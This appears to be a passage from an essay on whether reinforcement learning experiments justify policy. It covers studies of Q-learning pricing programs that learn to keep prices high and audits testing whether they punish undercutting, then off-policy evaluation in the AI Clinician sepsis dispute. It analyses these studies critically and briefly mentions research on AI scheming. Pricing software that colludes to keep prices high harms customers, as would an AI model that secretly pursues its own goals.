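The results for three and four firms are striking because early laboratory studies with people rarely found tacit collusion among three sellers and almost never among four, although some later studies did. Entry and exit weakened the result most. Punishments became mild and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases, so high prices in the market with entry and exit are weaker evidence of collusion.

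Further support comes from a market with different rules, in an experiment by the economist Timo Klein that Calvano and colleagues summarise. Two Q-learning firms took turns setting prices, and each price lasted for two periods. With six possible prices, profits ended up roughly midway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

Slow learning is a more serious difficulty. With settings in the middle of the tested range, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if firms changed their prices every five minutes. Prices began to rise well before the end, and a firm could train its program in a simulator before using it. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each program had learned to coordinate with a particular rival. The new pairs then recovered most of the gain in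 less than a tenth of the original learning time. Training in advance may therefore shorten the wait, but it doesn't remove it.

Calvano and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and list other limits. They tested the complications separately, whereas real markets have many at once. They did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs, which could make it hard for a rival to tell whether that firm cut its price to undercut it. Both programs were also of the same type, which may have made coordination easier.

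### How one instance can change a regulator's mind

One sound counterexample would be enough to refute an antitrust official who believed that programs told only to maximise profit can never learn to keep prices high by threatening retaliation. The counterexample can come from an imaginary market, because the belief is about what such programs can learn in any market. It must still meet the first two requirements for any use of an experiment, that the result is reliable and that researchers have correctly identified its cause. The repeated sessions and the forced price cuts are good evidence on both.

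The official could still hold a narrower belief, that collusion can't happen in a real market. This is harder to refute, because real markets might have some feature that always prevents it. Each robustness check can remove a reason for thinking collusion impossible, though none can show how often it occurs. The official can no longer assume that a third seller or unequal costs would be enough to prevent it, but the years the algorithms spend learning are still a good argument.

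Critics can object that a programmer can build a toy market to produce almost any outcome, and that a regulator can't investigate every harm someone has simulated. The force of this objection depends on how much of the result the designers built in. If Calvano and colleagues had programmed the sellers to match each other's prices, the high prices would have been uninformative. Instead, they used a standard learning method and a standard model of competition, and rewarded each seller only for its own profit. Their experiment therefore showed that these ingredients can produce collusion.

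A regulator can use a single positive result to reject the claim that a harm never occurs, but needs another kind of evidence to conclude that the harm is rare. For example, a hundred toy markets without collusion would not show that the next one was safe, since a different algorithm or a longer run might produce collusion.

To estimate how likely collusion is, the regulator would need to know how often firms use learning programs, how often their rivals do too, and how often prices stay stable for long enough. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all markets meet the first condition, half of those meet the second, and half of those meet the third. Collusion would then be possible in one market in eight, which could justify a cheap inquiry because the potential harm is large. A ban on learning programs would need stronger evidence, because it would also give up their benefits, such as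 faster responses to changes in cost.

### From "can happen" to "will happen"

In their conclusion, Calvano and colleagues write that Q-learning programs "systematically learn to collude". This describes their sessions fairly, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim about markets. The 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings differed only in their random numbers. If nearly all of them ended in high prices, the experiment is reliable, but this doesn't mean nearly all real markets would end the same way. Likewise, a profit gain of 85% is an average over simulated sessions, not a forecast of what firms will earn.

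Calvano and colleagues are more cautious in their advice to competition authorities. They write that the findings "should probably ring an alarm bell" and that algorithmic collusion "might not be that improbable", and they ask for more research on whether the results hold outside the experiment. In their article for competition specialists, they describe a real risk whose seriousness is still hard to assess, but in the conclusion they call autonomous collusion "a real possibility, if not already a fact". The suggestion that it may already be a fact goes beyond what a simulation could show and depends on early price data from German petrol stations.

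Later that year, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), including the legal economist Joseph Harrington, argued in *Science* that the simulations and the petrol data together justified a change of policy. Courts look for communication between firms because they cannot see the pricing rules in employees' heads, but an auditor can test a pricing program by imposing a price cut and watching the response, much as the researchers had done. They proposed that antitrust policy target the learned rules, either by making some of them unlawful or by holding firms responsible for what their programs learn.

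This proposal needs more support than the warning does. The forced price cut worked as a test on programs the researchers had built, in a market whose competitive price they could calculate. The *Science* article acknowledges that a practical test would be difficult to develop and that courts might not accept such technical evidence. It therefore calls for a research programme to produce collusion in more realistic simulated markets, identify the rules behind it, and look for ways to prevent programs from learning them. An earlier draft, *Protecting Consumers from High Prices Due to AI*, is especially clear about the difference between "can" and "will". It says that collusion has occurred "in the virtual world" and that society is defenceless "should it occur in the real world".

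### A proof that high prices can persist

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues thought a mathematical analysis of competing Q-learning programs was out of reach. In *Learning to Charge More* (2026), Chica, Guo and Lerman proved some results for a simplified case. In their model, any number of firms choose prices from a finite list and remember only the previous period. The firms experiment until a deadline, after which each always picks the price with the highest estimated value. There is a competitive price and a higher price at which every firm would earn more.

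Chica and colleagues prove that all the firms will charge the higher price forever after the deadline if two conditions hold for each of them, provided that the learning rate doesn't shrink too fast:

1. **The higher price has the highest estimate.** This must be true both after the prices charged in the last period of experimenting and after a period in which everyone charged the higher price.
2. **The estimates for other prices are not too high.** After everyone has charged the higher price, a firm's estimate for switching to any other price must be no more than π / (1 − γ), where π is its profit per period at the higher price and γ is the discount factor. This is the value of earning π forever.

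With the monopoly profit of 0.3375 and a discount factor of 0.95, the limit is 6.75. Suppose that after a period at the high price, a firm's estimates are 6.5 for staying there and 6.3 for undercutting. The firm stays, and its estimate of 6.5 rises towards 6.75, so the firm never has a reason to switch. The second condition rules out estimates such as 7.2 and 7.0. With those, the firm would also stay at first, but its estimate for the high price would gradually fall towards 6.75, and the firm would try undercutting once that estimate dropped below 7.0.

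The result also holds when exploration fades quickly enough, as it did in the 2020 experiment, instead of stopping at a deadline. This helps explain why high prices last once programs have learned them. Undercutting doesn't have to be a bad idea in reality for either condition to hold, because both conditions concern the estimates the program happens to have when it stops experimenting.

A second theorem shows that programs can reach these conditions from estimates that all start at zero. During the experimental phase, each program chooses prices at random but favours those with higher estimates. If every firm picks the higher price in every period before the deadline, the firms never learn that undercutting would be more profitable, and they stay at the high price. Chica and colleagues calculate the chance of this happening, which gives a guaranteed minimum probability of high prices. The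 minimum is always above zero but tiny. With two firms and 15 prices, it is at most 1 in 50,625. The true probability may be much larger, since firms can reach the high price in many other ways.

The same argument shows that firms can get stuck at the competitive price, as long as they make some profit there. The theorem therefore supports the claim that high prices can emerge without communication, but not that they emerge more often than competitive ones.

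It also reveals a weakness in the proposed audit. In the second theorem, firms keep prices high because they have never tried undercutting, and they need not have learned to punish it. Chica and colleagues warn that tests for punishment can miss this. An auditor who forced a price cut and saw no retaliation might clear the programs, even though customers would pay just as much as if the firms had colluded.

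## The view that a result describes its own experiment until shown otherwise

Sceptics would ask both the ministry and the regulator to show that a result holds outside the experiment before they act on it. Even a reproducible result can mislead policymakers, because a policy aimed at the wrong cause may do nothing. The pricing experiment is a good test of this view because its high prices are easy to reproduce, but economists still disagree about what causes them.

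### Seeds, tuning and benchmarks

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024), a guide to running RL experiments, compares an agent to a rat in a maze. A researcher shouldn't judge an algorithm by one run, just as a biologist wouldn't judge a breed of rats by one animal. Two agents with the same algorithm can start from different random numbers, make different early choices, and so learn from different experiences. In the guide's example, one run of a simple agent in a small maze ended close to perfect, but the best and worst of the repeated runs were far apart.

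Patterson and colleagues suggest at least 15 runs of each algorithm in a comparison, and more if the results are still unclear. Suppose an algorithm succeeds in 60% of runs. A researcher who runs it three times has a 22% chance of seeing three successes and concluding that it always works. With 15 runs, the chance that every run succeeds is about 1 in 2,000.

Tuning can mislead in a similar way. The developers of SimPLe, an algorithm for playing Atari video games with little practice, reported that it beat an older algorithm called Rainbow. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger (Castro, 2025, *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*). The original result partly reflected how much work had gone into each algorithm's settings.

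Castro is mainly concerned that researchers treat a benchmark as if it were the problem it was meant to represent. Atari games are supposed to show which algorithms learn well in general, but when Castro compared Rainbow with DQN on several sets of games, the ranking depended on the set. The length of training can change rankings too. Some choices are built into the software: two common packages end a game when the player loses a life and two others don't, which can have a large effect on scores. Many researchers also tune their algorithms on the same games they use to report results. When an official reads that one RL method "outperforms" another, the claim may therefore hold only for the games tested.

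The pricing experiment holds up well by these standards. The high prices appeared across many sessions and settings, and other researchers have reproduced them. Its critics mostly accept that prices rise in the simulation, but they question whether any firm could wait that long, whether rivals would use programs so similar, and whether the programs punish undercutting at all.

### Four hundred thousand periods

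The most detailed critique is *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), which points out that the programs in the pricing experiment needed between about 400,000 and several million periods to settle. At one price a day, 400,000 periods take about 1,100 years. At one price a minute, they take 278 days, but few sellers could learn much from a minute's sales. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) notes that a period has to be long enough for customers to react to the new price and for the firm to see the effect on its profit.

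The simulated firms also discount future profits too heavily to benefit. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, all profits after period 165 together add less than 0.1% to the total that each program is supposed to maximise. The profit gain of 85% occurs hundreds of thousands of periods later, when profits add almost nothing to that total.

On average, the programs pick their prices at random in more than 164 of those first 165 periods. They still earn more than they would under competition, but only because of the list of prices they can choose from. The list runs from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, so random picks average about 1.70 and earn 0.280 per period, compared with 0.223 under competition. If the list were centred on the competitive price, random picks would earn 22% less than competitive pricing.

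This objection is very strong against the experiment as published, but weaker against the possibility of collusion in general. With a discount factor of 0.95 per minute, a firm would value a profit an hour away at 5% of the same profit now. A real firm that changed its prices every minute would have a discount factor very close to 1, and might be willing to wait 278 days.

Collusion is more valuable to a more patient firm. But in a simpler market with only two prices, Den Boer and colleagues found that the share of runs ending in collusive strategies fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1, even when exploration faded more slowly. They suggest that the algorithm's estimates have much further to rise when the future counts for more, and that exploration ends before they get there.

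The two-price market also helps explain why learning is slow. Each firm charges either the competitive price or the monopoly price and remembers only the last period, which leaves 16 possible strategies. Den Boer and colleagues could check every pair for an *equilibrium*, in which neither firm would gain by switching to another strategy. They found three:

- **Always low.** Both firms charge the competitive price whatever happens.
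- **Grim trigger.** Both charge the high price until one of them cuts, and then the low price forever.
- **Win-stay, lose-shift.** Both charge the high price after a period in which their prices matched, and the low price after a period in which they differed.

Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift punish undercutting, but punishment is useless against a rival that still picks most of its prices at random. At the exploration rate den Boer and colleagues used, grim trigger became an equilibrium only after 6,633 periods, and win-stay, lose-shift only after 12,308. Most programs were charging the low price by then, so they could learn the benefit of high prices only if both happened to try one in the same period. The chance of that was about 2% per period at first and less than 0.01% by period 40,000.

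41% of the runs reached win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% reached grim trigger, and 3.6% settled on low prices. The other 53% or so ended in pairs of strategies that were not equilibria. Yet both firms were charging the high price about 75% of the time, so a substantial share of the high prices came from runs that had not reached a collusive equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues acknowledge that the proportions might differ with 15 prices, where there are far too many strategies to list.

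### A faster algorithm

Calvano and colleagues had suggested that more advanced algorithms would learn sooner, and Frick tested this in the same market. He used *soft actor-critic*, which trains one neural network to estimate the value of each price and another to choose prices. Q-learning updates one table entry at a time and treats prices of 1.62 and 1.66 as unrelated. When soft actor-critic updates its estimate for one price, it also adjusts its estimates for nearby prices, and it can explore less when it already has a clearly better choice.

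After 50,000 periods, Frick stopped the learning and forced one firm to undercut the other for a single period. In 36% of these tests, the price cut didn't pay. If firms set a price once an hour, 50,000 periods would take about six years and a million would take 114.

Some of Frick's other figures are reasons for caution. The average profit gain was about 30%, below the 40% he gives for picking prices at random from the same range. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, the share of unprofitable cuts was even higher, at 41%. A firm has little to gain from undercutting at those prices, so an unprofitable cut alone doesn't indicate collusion. The responses at the end of training are better evidence. When a cut was unprofitable, the rival lowered its price and then both prices gradually rose again. Frick also examined one run closely and found that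 small cuts led back to the high price, while larger ones led to a price near the competitive level.

The experiment therefore weakens the objection about time, although six years is still long. Only a minority of the tests provide evidence of learned punishment. A side result may matter more to customers. With another algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, the profit gain passed 80% after around 5,000 periods, or seven months if prices are set hourly. Those programs charged high prices whatever their rival did. A competitor could easily have exploited them, but until one did, customers would have paid nearly as much as under a monopoly.

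### Identical programs and a simple rival

Both firms in the pricing experiment start the same algorithm at the same moment, with the same learning rate, exploration schedule, price list and initial estimates. Those estimates come from the profit formula, which the programs aren't supposed to know. Den Boer and colleagues expect the outcome to hold under moderate differences in the learning settings but are less sure about different starting times. The later version of *Artificial Collusion*, in the journal *Management Science*, argues that so much synchronisation suggests the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement, which antitrust law already forbids.

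It's also unclear why a firm would choose Q-learning. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), there is no evidence that Q-learning is particularly widespread in pricing. Den Boer and colleagues compared Q-learning with Exp3, a simple method that ignores the rival's prices. Exp3 scores each price the firm can charge by the profits it has brought, and picks higher-scoring prices more often.

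They measured each firm's discounted profit on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly. The figures below use a discount factor of 0.9999, which fits a firm that changes its price daily and faces an annual interest rate of 3.7%.

| The firm uses | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Q-learning | 0.26 | 0.49 |

Two firms that both use Q-learning earn more than two that both use Exp3. But a firm earns more with Exp3 whichever program its rival uses, so the choice of program is a prisoner's dilemma. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that anyone who predicts collusion between Q-learning programs must explain why neither firm would switch to Exp3.

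The comparison is less damaging than it looks because it covers only the first 84,516 periods. At that point, Q-learning still picks about 71% of its prices at random under this test's exploration schedule, so Exp3 is mostly beating a program that has barely begun to use what it has learned. The table is good evidence that learning with Q-learning is expensive, but it provides little evidence of how Exp3 would do against a Q-learning program that had finished learning.

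A firm that wanted to collude could also do so without a learning algorithm. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a Q-learning strategy that rewards cooperation and punishes a price cut for one period, and points out that a firm might write this rule into its software itself. Den Boer and colleagues also believe effective colluding programs are possible, and cite two published attempts. Such a program would probably need one part that finds a collusive price, another that competes, and a way to tell which kind of rival it faces. They think competition authorities should learn to recognise these structures in code. The *Management Science* version states that there is no reason yet to be very suspicious of pricing software, except where firms use it to run a cartel or design it to collude.

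### Learning only from the price charged

The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes investigated whether the high prices came from the way Q-learning updates its estimates. In *asynchronous* updating, the program corrects only the estimate for the price it charged that period. In *synchronous* updating, it also works out what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and corrects all the estimates at once. They simulated programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. When these programs updated synchronously, prices fell to the competitive level. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) summarises their finding as evidence that the collusive behaviour comes from asynchronous updating.

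The demand formula from the pricing experiment can illustrate the difference. Suppose both firms charge about 1.78 and earn 0.322 each, and one could earn 0.354 by cutting its price to 1.62. Its pricing program estimates that 1.62 would earn only 0.30, because it last tried that price when its rival was charging less. With asynchronous updating, the program corrects this estimate only if it tries 1.62 again, which it won't do once exploration has faded. With synchronous updating and a learning rate of 0.15, the estimate rises above 0.322 after four periods. The program then undercuts its rival, the rival soon does the same, and prices fall.

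Den Boer and colleagues read the result as a sign that slightly more intelligent programs would compete. But synchronous updating requires knowledge of demand that a real firm may not have. The simulated programs also have no memory, so they can't punish a rival for undercutting them. The simulations therefore don't show whether programs that remember past prices and value future profits would use such punishment to keep prices high.

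Calvano and his co-authors addressed this in later work by distinguishing two kinds of high prices. Chica and colleagues explain that collusion is *genuine* if rewards and punishments sustain it, and *spurious* if the programs have merely failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. For example, collusion is spurious when programs settle on high prices because they started with estimates that were far too high. Calvano and his co-authors classified the collusion in their 2020 experiment as genuine, because the programs responded to a forced price cut and the outcome depended on how much weight they gave to the future.

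### A price war without an effective threat

Den Boer and colleagues argue that a response to a forced cut isn't enough to show that collusion is genuine. They constructed a pair of strategies for the two-price market that produces the same pattern without being an equilibrium:

| Prices in the last period | Firm 1 now charges | Firm 2 now charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| Firm 1 low, firm 2 high | Low | Low |
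| Firm 1 high, firm 2 low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

Suppose both prices are high and a researcher forces firm 1 to cut its price once. Both firms charge the low price in the next period and return to the high price in the one after. Over its two periods at the low price, firm 1 earns 0.368 + 0.95 × 0.223, or about 0.58. It would have earned 0.66 without the cut, so firm 2 seems to have punished it successfully.

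But firm 1 never punishes firm 2. If firm 2 charged the low price in every period, firm 1 would keep charging the high price, and firm 2 would earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338. Firm 2's strategy doesn't undercut firm 1, even though nothing deters it from doing so.

The example proves that the test can mislead, but not that it often does. A researcher who forced firm 2 to cut its price would have found the weakness immediately. Den Boer and colleagues also complained that Calvano and colleagues had mostly reported averages, which could hide many sessions with no punishment at all. To settle either point, someone had to examine many trained pairs one by one.

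### An audit of 1,024 pairs

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt the market with 15 prices, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs for two million periods each, and then switched off learning and exploration. They measured prices with an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The index averaged 0.67, or a price of about 1.78.

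Their first results supported Calvano and colleagues, showing that the averages in the original experiment were representative of most pairs. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. In 98% of pairs, both prices returned to their earlier pattern, after 4.7 periods on average. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. The average gain was 0.035 in the period of the cut, and the average loss afterwards was 0.208.

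Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. A cartel would have little reason to object, since the rival gains customers. Yet in 960 pairs the rival cut its price, on average to about 1.51, and prices then recovered just as they had after an undercut. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin had already found the same response in this market. This response alone doesn't rule out a punishment scheme, which could in principle apply to any departure from the agreed price. But it suggests another explanation, that the programs react to anything unfamiliar.

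The structure of the strategies supports this explanation. Once learning stops, the last two prices determine the next two, so a researcher can trace what follows from each of the 225 possible price combinations. In 914 of the trained pairs, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle. Prices in those pairs had to end up there after any price cut, rise or other disturbance, whether or not anyone had been punished.

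For comparison, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled tables with random numbers and repeated the forced price cut. These untrained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, taking 14 periods on average, while the trained pairs returned in 99%, taking about five. Training made the return faster and more reliable, but an auditor who treated the return itself as a sign of collusion would also suspect most pairs of random tables.

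They also matched each program with a scripted opponent that used grim trigger, charging the high price until it was undercut and the low price forever after. A program that had learned to avoid punishment should have kept its own price high, but 77% of the programs undercut the opponent within four periods. This test is somewhat harsh, since the programs had never met such an opponent and could no longer learn. It shows that they had no general rule for dealing with a rival that punishes, though they might have learned one with practice.

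The table format did not cause this. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishing strategies by hand, one forgiving and one permanent, and both fitted into the same 225-state table and worked as intended. But the trained strategies looked almost random away from the usual prices. As exploration fades, the programs visit fewer combinations of prices, so most of the table keeps its initial estimates or reflects only a few visits.

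If that is the cause, a longer list of prices should weaken coordination, because the same amount of practice has to cover more combinations. With two million periods of training, the index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues had reported a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices. They measured profit instead of price, but that alone can't explain the difference. They also let training continue until the strategies settled, which probably gave their programs much more practice.

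### Swapped partners

A rule that punishes undercutting should be useful against more than one rival. To test this, Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn trained pairs of programs in separate sessions that differed only in their random numbers, then swapped the partners with learning switched off. In their 20-price market, average play returned to the competitive level. They concluded that each program had *overfitted* to its partner, as a student might memorise the answers to one practice exam.

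Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random matches between their trained programs. The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 (a drop in price from about 1.78 to about 1.53). The drop was just as large when the two programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so learning the same price had not given them a shared way of returning to it.

Calvano and colleagues had found a similar collapse, followed by a recovery when the programs kept learning. The two experiments agree on the facts and differ mainly in what they test. The new experiment resembles a firm that trains its software in a simulator and then freezes it, while the old one resembles a firm that lets its software keep learning. But Eschenbaum and his co-authors also found that collusion survived a change of partner when each program could remember only its own last price. The programs' dependence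 on a particular partner therefore results from how they were designed, and other designs may not share it.

### The most profitable deviation

The forced price cut covers only one way of deviating, in which a program undercuts once and then returns to its old strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso asked how much a program could gain by planning every later price too. If the partner's strategy is held fixed, this is the same kind of problem as the town with two levels of infection, but with 225 states instead of two, and a computer can solve it exactly.

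The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already earning as much as they could, and only one pair consisted of two such programs.

A single price cut loses money because the program then falls back on its own strategy for prices it has rarely seen, and that strategy is poor. A longer plan that departs from the usual price gains much more because the program changes its later choices as well. Calvano and colleagues had found that in about half of their sessions neither program could do better at the prices they normally charged, and that the average loss elsewhere was small. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, that calculation considered changing only one price at a time, so both results can be true.

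Their main experiment used a fixed length of training, which could have ended before the programs finished learning. They therefore trained five more pairs until the strategies stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues had done. The same patterns appeared, but the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the fall suggests that longer training removes part of the gain.

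No one has yet applied the same test to Frick's results. When he repeated the undercut for five periods, 83% of the cuts that had been unprofitable remained so, and the rest gained only hundredths of a percent. This is better evidence than a single cut, but he didn't calculate the best possible plan. The neural networks in his experiment may have learned a more complete form of punishment than Q-learning does.

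After the audit, the finding of high prices stands, but there is much less reason to think that the threat of retaliation sustains them. Retaliation makes one simple kind of undercutting unprofitable, but a much better kind remains available, and the programs never try it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the outcome as a convention between two programs, in which each acts sensibly on beliefs that it no longer tests. Critics of research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, similarly warn against inferring a motive from a pattern of behaviour.

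The sceptics' standard also applies to the audit, which covers only one demand formula, one discount factor and programs that store their estimates in tables. The audit can't establish that no pricing algorithm learns to punish, but it does show that the experiment most often cited for learned punishment is weak evidence of it.

### Why the remedy depends on the cause

The cause of the high prices doesn't affect what customers pay, but it matters when a regulator decides how to respond.

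If programs follow a rule for punishing undercutting, an authority could look for that rule and forbid it, as Calvano, Harrington and their co-authors proposed. If the high prices depend on a particular pair of programs, there may be no such rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest disrupting the pair instead, for example through the entry of a new competitor or by retraining one of the programs. However, in the simulations where learning continued, programs with new partners regained much of their coordination after tens of thousands of periods. That would take weeks if prices were set every minute and decades if they were set daily, so the remedy might need frequent repetition only in the faster market.

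Better software would also have opposite effects in the two cases. A program that has not found a profitable price cut will start to compete once it can estimate what other prices would earn. Firms have a good reason to make that improvement if it raises profits by 10% or more, and a regulator could encourage it. If a rival would retaliate against a price cut, a better program would predict the retaliation and keep its price high. Waiting for the technology to improve is then a mistake, because better programs would collude more reliably.

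An authority that can't tell which case it faces can still monitor prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* treats anti-competitive pricing as the broader category and collusion as a special case, in which several firms' behaviour jointly keeps prices high. Monitoring addresses the broader problem and doesn't depend on what the programs have learned. But it requires an estimate of the competitive price, which is much easier to get in a simulated market than in a real one.

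## The view that a recommendation needs data from the place where it will apply

A competition authority that monitors prices collects its evidence from the market it wants to protect. Many statisticians and clinical researchers would likewise ask for data from the place where a recommendation will apply before anyone acts on a reinforcement learning result. They accept that a simulator can help prepare a decision, for instance by weeding out algorithms that learn too slowly, but they think only records or trials from that place can show that the recommendation is sound.

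Researchers have developed this view most fully in medicine, where an untested strategy could kill patients but hospitals keep detailed records of what doctors did and who survived.

### The AI Clinician

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid can also harm the organs, and decades of research haven't settled how much of either treatment a given patient needs. Doctors adjust the doses repeatedly over several days, and may not learn for weeks whether the patient survives.

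In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues applied RL to MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, to look for better doses of fluids and vasopressors. They summarised each patient's condition every four hours and sorted the summaries into 750 states. Each action combined one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, giving 25 actions. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

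They estimated from the records how often each action led from each state to every other state. This produced a much larger version of the table for the town with two levels of infection, from which a computer could calculate the best action in every state. The resulting strategy, the "AI Clinician", called for more vasopressor and less fluid on average than the doctors had given.

Komorowski and colleagues estimated that their learned policy would achieve better survival. In a second database, covering many American hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations. But no doctor had used those recommendations to treat anyone. Both results came from records of decisions doctors had made for their own reasons.

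### Importance weighting

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how a new strategy would have done from records of decisions made under another one. A common method is *importance weighting*, which relies on the patients whose doctors happened to do what the new strategy would have done. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula. In slightly simplified notation, the estimated value of the new strategy is

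V = (1/N) · Σ wₙ · Rₙ

Here N is the number of patients, Rₙ is the total reward for patient n, and wₙ is that patient's weight:

wₙ = product over all steps t of [ p_new(aₜ | sₜ) / p_doctors(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the new strategy would choose the action the patient received in that state, divided by the probability that the doctors would choose it. If the new strategy favours a treatment that doctors rarely gave, the few patients who received it count for more.

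Suppose doctors made two decisions for each of 80 patients, giving a drug with probability 0.25 the first time and 0.5 the second. The new strategy always gives the drug. A patient who received it both times has a weight of (1 / 0.25) × (1 / 0.5) = 8, and everybody else has a weight of 0. About 10 patients would receive it both times. If eight of those 10 survived, the estimate on the AI Clinician's scale would be 8 × (800 − 200) / 80 = 60. If seven survived, it would be 40.

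Chance can also push the estimate above 100, the highest score any strategy can get. If 12 patients received the drug both times and all survived, the formula would give 120. *Weighted importance sampling*, which Komorowski and colleagues used, prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N. This makes the estimates much steadier but can bias them somewhat.

Neither version works well for long series of decisions. If doctors agree with the new strategy half the time at each of 20 steps, the chance that a record matches it at every step is (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. A database of a million patients would contain about one usable record, with a weight of about a million, and the estimate would depend entirely on whether that patient lived. With 90% agreement at each step, about 12% of the records would be usable.

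Gottesman and colleagues found that this problem is serious in practice when they trained a strategy on MIMIC-III sepsis records, also with 750 states. Of 3,855 patients set aside for testing, only 25 on average had received the recommended treatment at every step. Those patients were not typical, since they had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a strategy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

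One weighted method ranked never treating anyone above every other strategy. The only records that matched this strategy were of patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and those patients were less ill to begin with. In principle the weights should correct for this by counting untreated patients with severe sepsis more heavily, but there were hardly any such patients.

Gottesman and colleagues' paper came out some months before the AI Clinician, and three members of the AI Clinician team, including Komorowski, worked on it. It also contains a warning about the kind of comparison the team later made in the second database. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose their strategy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but they got similar curves when the recommended doses were random and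 when the recommendation was never to treat anyone. Very ill patients receive very large doses and often die, and most recommended doses are small by comparison, so the patients with large gaps were mainly those already in the most danger. Low mortality among patients whose doses matched the advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice is good.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that giving no drugs had scored higher than the doctors in most of the AI Clinician study's test runs. They argued that the method gave too high a score to any strategy that avoided difficult cases. Once the AI Clinician's choice differs from the doctor's, the patient's record gets almost no weight in the AI Clinician's score, so a death in that record barely lowers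 that score but counts fully against the doctors.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the score for giving no drugs reflected only the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI Clinician had benefited in the same way, because it would then have recommended no drugs itself. This does not fully answer the criticism, because the AI Clinician found its doses by solving the simulator built from the records, and importance weighting was used afterwards to evaluate them. The estimate of its value could therefore depend on an unusual group of patients even if its advice was very different from "no drugs".

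The reply also reports that when Komorowski and colleagues ran the doctors' strategy in the simulator, 22.47% of the simulated patients died, compared with 22.5% of the real ones. This check shows that the simulator reproduces the care it was fitted to, but it is little evidence about treatments that doctors seldom gave. As a sensible precaution, the team had barred the AI Clinician from choosing very rare actions. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the patients had received the action it recommended. But if 5% of records matched at each step, only one in 400 would match for even two steps.

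Some of the other objections were weaker. Jeter and colleagues trained their own version of the AI Clinician and described a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while the program recommended no treatment. But they used different patients and one-hour steps, so the example can't show what the original would have done. They also wanted a reward for keeping blood pressure normal. Komorowski and colleagues answered that treatments that improved such short-term measures have sometimes worsened survival, which is a good reason to reward survival itself.

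The complaint about four-hour steps is stronger. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on a vasopressor within four hours. The summary of that period may then show normal pressure and a vasopressor, and the program may learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was coarse. They also described their system as nowhere near ready for patients and called for prospective testing before any clinical use, meaning tests in which researchers follow new patients from the start.

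### Severity that nobody recorded

A larger database would provide more matching records, but it would not remove *confounding*, which occurs when something affects both the treatment a patient gets and the outcome. Researchers can adjust for that factor if the records include it, but otherwise the estimate stays biased however many patients there are.

Suppose a drug has no effect, and half of 1,000 patients are severely ill. Doctors can see who is severely ill and treat those patients more often.

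| Patients | Number | Treated | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill (10% die) | 500 | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Severely ill (50% die) | 500 | 400 | 200 | 50 |

If the records include severity, treated patients get a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5 when mildly ill and 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 when severely ill. The estimated number of deaths if everyone got the drug is 10 × 5 + 200 × 1.25 = 300, or 30%, which is correct. If severity is missing, every treated patient gets a weight of 2, because half of all patients were treated. The estimate becomes 420 deaths, or 42%. The same method gives an estimated death rate of 18% if nobody got the drug. Data from a million patients would produce the same two wrong estimates with a smaller margin of error.

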